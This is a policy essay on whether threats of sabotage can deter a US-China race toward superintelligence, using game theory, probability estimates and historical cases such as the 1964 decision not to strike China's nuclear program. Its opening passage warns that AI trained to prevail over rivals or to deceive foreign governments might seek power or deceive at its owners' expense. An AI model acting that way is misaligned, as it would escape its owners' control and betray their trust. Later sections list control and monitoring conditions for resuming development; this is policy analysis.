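Deterrence could also make the eventual AI systems worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a standoff lasted for years, each state would want AI that strongly favored its own side, watched its rivals and countered them by any means short of escalation. An AI system that has to prevail over a powerful opponent has reason to seek power, and its designers have reason to encourage this. Such a system might later seek power at its owners' expense.

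The research on alignment training does not settle how serious this danger is. If advice on ethics can improve a model's behavior elsewhere, practice in deceiving foreign governments might worsen it. But if training usually affects only narrow contexts, as Lindsey reports, a model might learn to deceive rivals without deceiving its owners. Relying on that would be unwise, since the systems involved would be more capable than any researchers have studied.

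Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states would train AI to serve their own interests even without deterrence, so it is unclear how much danger deterrence adds. Deterrence would also give researchers more time to improve alignment, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which effect is larger. States could reduce the danger by keeping sabotage and military work out of the training of their most capable general-purpose models, though rivals would have trouble verifying this.

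### Secrecy in place of shared research

Threats give states a reason to hide their AI projects, and secrecy could slow the research that a delay was supposed to help. If one laboratory discovered that a common training method produced deceptive models, others might keep using it because nobody had told them. The public would also know less about the systems that governments were supposed to regulate.

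At the other extreme, *AI 2040* would make all AI research public. For a slowdown in the United States alone, the AI Futures Project prefers that companies publish only their safety research. Companies would have to release the code and results from a set share of their computing power, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to 25 percent if the arrangement worked. A company would then gain little by labeling ordinary product research as safety work, because its competitors could use the results.

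Openness also has drawbacks. Companies might leave their best methods out of safety experiments to keep them secret, which would make the findings less useful. Published research could also help rivals and terrorists. Independent auditors could let companies withhold the most sensitive parts, but a state that feared an attack might not admit auditors. So a threat could create time for safety research, but governments would need a separate agreement to share it.

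### What must happen before development resumes

Governments should settle the conditions for resuming development before a delay begins, or each will be tempted to choose conditions that suit its own position. A threatened state also needs to know what would end the threat. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar rule for deciding when to slow down. Officials would set a threshold for risky automated research in advance, and if a company crossed it, they would encourage the company to move resources into other work. Thresholds for resuming could include:

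1. **Control of the next system.** Developers can show independent evaluators that they could control a model somewhat more capable than the one they plan to build. The standard rises with each step, and superintelligence would need the strongest evidence.
2. **Alignment that carries over.** Models behave well in situations unlike their training, including when they do not recognize a test.
3. **Monitoring that does not rely on written reasoning.** It also has to work fast enough for people to stop a model before it does serious harm.
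4. **Security against theft.** A thief cannot easily take a dangerous model and run it without the developer's safeguards.
5. **Verified compliance.** Each government can tell whether the other is keeping to the agreed pace, early enough to respond.
6. **A gradual restart.** Limits rise in small steps, so that unused chips and better algorithms do not all take effect at once.
7. **Protection from dominance.** States have agreed how to share access and benefits, so that no country expects the restart to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

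The first three conditions mainly address loss of control, while the seventh addresses a rival's dominance. If only the first three or only the seventh were met, there would still be a reason for threats.

Governments would also have to decide how much risk to accept. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests a limit of roughly 1 percent existential risk per company per month, based on what the United States could achieve without China's help. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30 percent. The project calls this limit enormously high but thinks even this would be extremely difficult to meet. An international agreement could set a much lower limit, because no country outside it would be about to overtake its members.

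If talks with China failed and its government seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The American lead might allow about a year of slower development. Verification equipment and better monitors might be ready by then, but reliable alignment and most of the societal work probably would not.

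## Whether the threats would restrain rivals or start a war

Threats could gain time for safety research, but that time would be worth little if the threats led to a nuclear war. The risk of war depends on whether the builder slows down and, if it doesn't, whether its rival attacks. Political scientists studied the rival's choice long before anyone worried about AI, because states have often had to choose between fighting now and facing a stronger enemy later.

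### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments do not avoid it by agreeing on a settlement that reflects the war's likely result. One answer is a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger may sincerely offer its rival a generous deal, but nothing will hold it to that deal once it is stronger.

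Suppose two states, one ahead in AI and one behind, are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 10, so each can expect 40 from fighting now. The leader is about to finish a system that would raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. It could then expect 80 from a war, so it would accept no less in a deal, leaving the laggard at most 20. The laggard therefore does better by fighting now. To avoid this, the leader would gladly promise the laggard 45, since keeping 55 is better than the 40 it would get from an early war. But the laggard knows that the leader could soon get 80 by breaking its promise.

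In this example, the laggard has reason to attack because the coming shift in power (40 points) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war (20). If each side would lose 25 points, their combined losses would exceed the shift and a deal could hold. Nuclear weapons greatly increase the losses from war, which helps explain why nuclear powers have not fought preventive wars against each other. But a government that expected to lose its independence might accept even those losses.

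Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of a shift in power, as well as its size, affects whether it leads to war. A rising state can keep its rival content with concessions if power shifts slowly, but it may be unable to concede enough in time if power shifts quickly. An intelligence recursion that took five years would therefore be less likely to cause a war than one that took five months, even if both ended with the same balance of power.

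Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that states choose whether to seek more power. A state that expects a rival to notice the attempt and attack has no reason to make it, so the threat can prevent both the attempt and the war. War becomes a danger when the rival has to guess whether a state is making the attempt. The rival may even attack a state that isn't, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

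This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, and it shows that MAIM needs two conditions to hold. An attack must hurt the rival less than the shift in power would, and the rival must be able to see what the builder is doing. The first condition is plausible because covert sabotage would hurt the rival relatively little. The second is much harder to meet, since even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, struggled to say how close the company was to automating its research.

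### Delaney's three-step estimate

Delaney puts numbers on the case in which the United States leads and China objects:

1. There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will act against American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

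Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The other 75 percent contains three very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The most dangerous outcome, at 17 percent, is that China attacks successfully and the United States does not hold back. This would not always lead to war, because the United States might simply continue in better protected data centers. But after a successful attack, the odds of American restraint are only three to two. War could also follow in the 28 percent of cases where China's attack fails or China never attacks.

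By Delaney's definition, the attacks have already delayed American AI by six months before the United States decides whether to back down. So the chance of such a delay is 42 percent, and the chance of both the delay and American restraint is 25 percent.

These numbers are personal judgments. Delaney finds the strategic case for Chinese action strong but thinks starting such attacks would be psychologically and institutionally difficult. Mazarr, who does not find the threat credible without nuclear weapons, would presumably give the second step a much lower probability. If that probability were 20 percent, the final result would be about 8 percent.

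Delaney treats the steps as "largely independent" but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Multiplying the estimates is still valid, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but changing one estimate may require changing another. Suppose the United States publicly commits to severe retaliation, which cuts the chance of its backing down from 60 to 30 percent. If China remained just as likely to act, the chance of the most dangerous outcome would rise from 17 to 29 percent. If the warning also cut the chance of Chinese action from 60 to 20 percent, the chance of that outcome would fall to about 10 percent, and the chance of a delay followed by restraint would fall to about 4 percent. The commitment could therefore make a clash less likely, but only by making China's threat ineffective.

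Strong evidence that superintelligence was close could make China more afraid and more willing to act, but it could also give the United States more reason to finish building it.

The table leaves out the best result for deterrence, in which China's threat could be so believable that the United States slowed down before any attack. Delaney allows for this, saying that if the US government expected to be attacked and then give in, it might do best not to race, at least not visibly. But a secret race is the situation in which Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars.

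### What studies and games suggest

Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war over AGI might lead to an attack, and concluded that the probability of war is low. A state seemed more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their paper, reports the same findings and, according to Import AI, puts the odds of attack highest when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change and lasting gains for whoever is first.

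A plausible reason for the difference is that a state with AGI would face a weaker opponent and so would lose less in a war, while a state without AGI would have to act on a forecast. If laggards seldom attack, MAIM's threat is hard to believe. But if the winner is more likely to attack, preventing any state from winning alone would remove the more likely cause of war.

In the Perry World House volume, Mueller argues that AI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a new reason to fight and deterrence then failed. States have had plenty of reasons to fight in the past 80 years, but wars between them have been rare. Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop the United States. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, learn from them and put the technology to better use, in which case spying would serve China better than sabotage.

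Mueller is less reassuring about small attacks. A victim would hardly use nuclear weapons over a minor act of sabotage, and it might not know whom to blame. If a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. A war over AI is therefore more likely to grow out of a limited attack than out of a deliberate decision to fight.

Players in games have been more willing to use force. In Intelligence Rising, people typically play in teams representing governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes turn to military action when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI," and that the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. RAND developed a game called Breakwater to explore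 what might destabilize the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and published its initial observations in 2026. Games can reveal routes to war that planners have overlooked, but they cannot show how likely a war is, because players' mistakes have no real consequences and a game that ends before anything dramatic happens is of little use to its designers.

### The strike on China that never came

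The United States has faced something like this choice with China before. In the early 1960s, American intelligence agencies knew that China was working on an atomic bomb, and President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate over how to respond from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

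In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The Pentagon studied ways to attack the program, and officials considered covert sabotage.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 against a strike on China's nuclear sites. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the military balance very little, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have strong reasons to be cautious. A strike might delay the program by only a few years and would do serious political damage. American analysts also could not be sure that they had found every important site. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

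On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. But they agreed to look closely at striking China's nuclear sites if the United States and China started fighting for some other reason. China carried out its first test a month later, and in 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing.

This is good evidence that governments can decide against preventive war even when they are alarmed and much stronger than their rival. China did not yet have nuclear weapons when the advisers met that September, and it had fallen out with its Soviet ally, so a strike then would have been far less dangerous than one on either superpower today. But Johnson's argument depended on his judgment that the bomb would not change much. An adviser who believed that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage (DSA)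 could not make that argument. The case is also weak evidence about whether threats work, since Washington never publicly threatened to attack China's program.

The advisers' exception may be the most relevant part today. Delaney similarly expects attacks on American data centers to seem less outlandish if the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan. A government might use a war that began for other reasons to destroy its rival's AI industry, even if it would never start a war over AI.

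### How a limited attack could grow

A government might correctly learn that a rival had begun a dangerous project but attack the wrong building. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because US officials believed it was involved in making nerve gas. The evidence later looked weak, and Sudan lost an important source of medicines. Data centers are even harder to tell apart from outside, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

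The victim may also refuse to believe that a strike was a mistake. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed faulty maps and apologized, but China did not accept the explanation. If American missiles hit a Chinese hospital's data center by mistake, an apology would probably not convince China either.

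The victim could also blame the wrong attacker. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. If Russia did so covertly during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would probably suspect China first.

AI data centers also support businesses, public services and armed forces, so Delaney warns that an attack on them may look more aggressive than the attacker intends. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If China disabled a site that was training a frontier model and also supported military logistics, American commanders might take it for the start of an attack on their forces. Damage to the power grid would carry an even greater risk of escalation, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among those that could justify a nuclear response.

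Placing AI projects in remote areas, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would help only if governments also moved other work elsewhere. A project's owner may prefer not to do this. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting possible targets close to civilians, the opposite of what MAIM requires.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that better cyber defense could leave missiles as the only way to stop an AI project. Attacks would then be rarer, but each would be more dangerous. Suppose a government would try covert sabotage in 20 crises, with a 1 percent risk of war each time. If sabotage stopped working, the government might give up in 18 of those crises and fire missiles in the other two, with a 25 percent risk of war each time. Attacks would fall by 90 percent, but the expected number of wars would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

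An escalation ladder is supposed to let each side show alarm without starting a war, but this works only if the other side reads the signals correctly. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A cyberattack meant as a warning would be even harder to interpret, because the attackers may also have entered systems the victim has not checked.

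Fearon, writing in the Perry World House volume, thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike. Sabotaging AI projects could help create such a crisis, especially if neither government knew what the other had already compromised.

### The risk of war without threats

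Supporters of MAIM reply that an unrestrained race could also cause a war, with no agreed escalation ladder to slow it down. Katzke and Futerman, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly conclude that racing could lead to war. A state that is behind and expects to lose everything may attack even if it has never made a threat.

Rendall and colleagues describe further dangers. A race would speed up the use of AI in weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that feared losing its nuclear forces might let an automated system decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. One side might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its systems, leaving both sides expecting to win.

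MAIM would probably reduce the first of these dangers if it slowed the race. But it could increase the last, because it encourages states to prepare hidden ways into each other's computers. Fearon sees a possible benefit in this, since leaders who cannot trust their own systems may hesitate to start any complicated operation. That safety is fragile, because it would disappear if one side became confident that it had removed the hidden access from its systems.

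In both situations, the risk of war depends on how likely somebody is to race, how likely the race is to provoke an attack, and how likely the attack is to become a war. In the table, which uses invented numbers, threats make an attack more likely because leaders have prepared for it and do not want to appear to be bluffing. Threats also make the attack less likely to become a war, because both sides have discussed the escalation ladder.

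| Situation | Somebody races | The race provokes an attack | The attack becomes a war | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Threats that restrain rivals a little | 50% | 30% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Threats that restrain rivals a lot | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.8% |

With these numbers, threats reduce the risk of war only if they bring the chance of a race below about 33 percent. So besides showing that a race is dangerous, MAIM's supporters need to show that threats would substantially change the builder's behavior, or that an agreed ladder would make attacks much safer.

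The evidence that threats would change the builder's behavior is weak. Iran kept enriching uranium despite years of threats, and in tabletop exercises the sabotaged side usually carried on. Threats have worked better on countries that depended on the state making them. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such pressure works best on dependent states and often works before they start a weapons program, so nobody notices the success. China and the United States trade with each other, but neither relies on the other for its survival. Threats should therefore work better against a smaller country that needs American chips than against either superpower.

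The claim about the escalation ladder is more plausible, but governments would first have to hold talks and agree on the ladder. Otherwise, a threat could make an attack more likely without making it less dangerous.

### Whether threats make agreement easier

Fear has sometimes helped rivals cooperate. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the fear of sabotage will likewise push states to build a system of inspections. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be much more likely to escalate.

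The Cuban missile crisis is an encouraging but uncomfortable example, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war before they cooperated. Both also already had the weapons they were negotiating about, so neither expected the other to become dominant during the talks.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If both governments accepted this argument, neither would need threats to persuade the other to hold back. A threat could still reassure a state that it would not be helpless if its rival cheated.

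In the last version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If each state can sabotage a cheater, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3, and holding back alone might be worth 0.5 instead of 0, because the victim can limit the damage. If mutual restraint is still worth 5 and a mutual race 1, a state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival will.

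Threats make racing less rewarding, which would make agreement much easier if trust stayed the same, but they also affect trust. For example, a state might hold back because it sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will too. If the rival then starts preparing to attack its data centers and that chance falls to 10 percent, the state will race, even though the threat has made racing less rewarding. Iran's refusal to discuss monitoring under military threat suggests that the loss of trust can be the larger effect.

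A government could reduce that loss by threatening the rival privately and accepting the same limits itself, but the rival would still need assurance that the pressure would end if it complied.

In Root's simplest game, which ends in mutual sabotage, the two states play only once. When players expect to meet repeatedly, each can cooperate for as long as the other does, because a player who cheats can be punished later. Arms control between the superpowers relied partly on this expectation. But a state that thought it was weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage would not expect its rival to be able to punish it afterward. A threat could therefore sustain an agreement while both states were far from superintelligence, but fail once one of them believed it was close.
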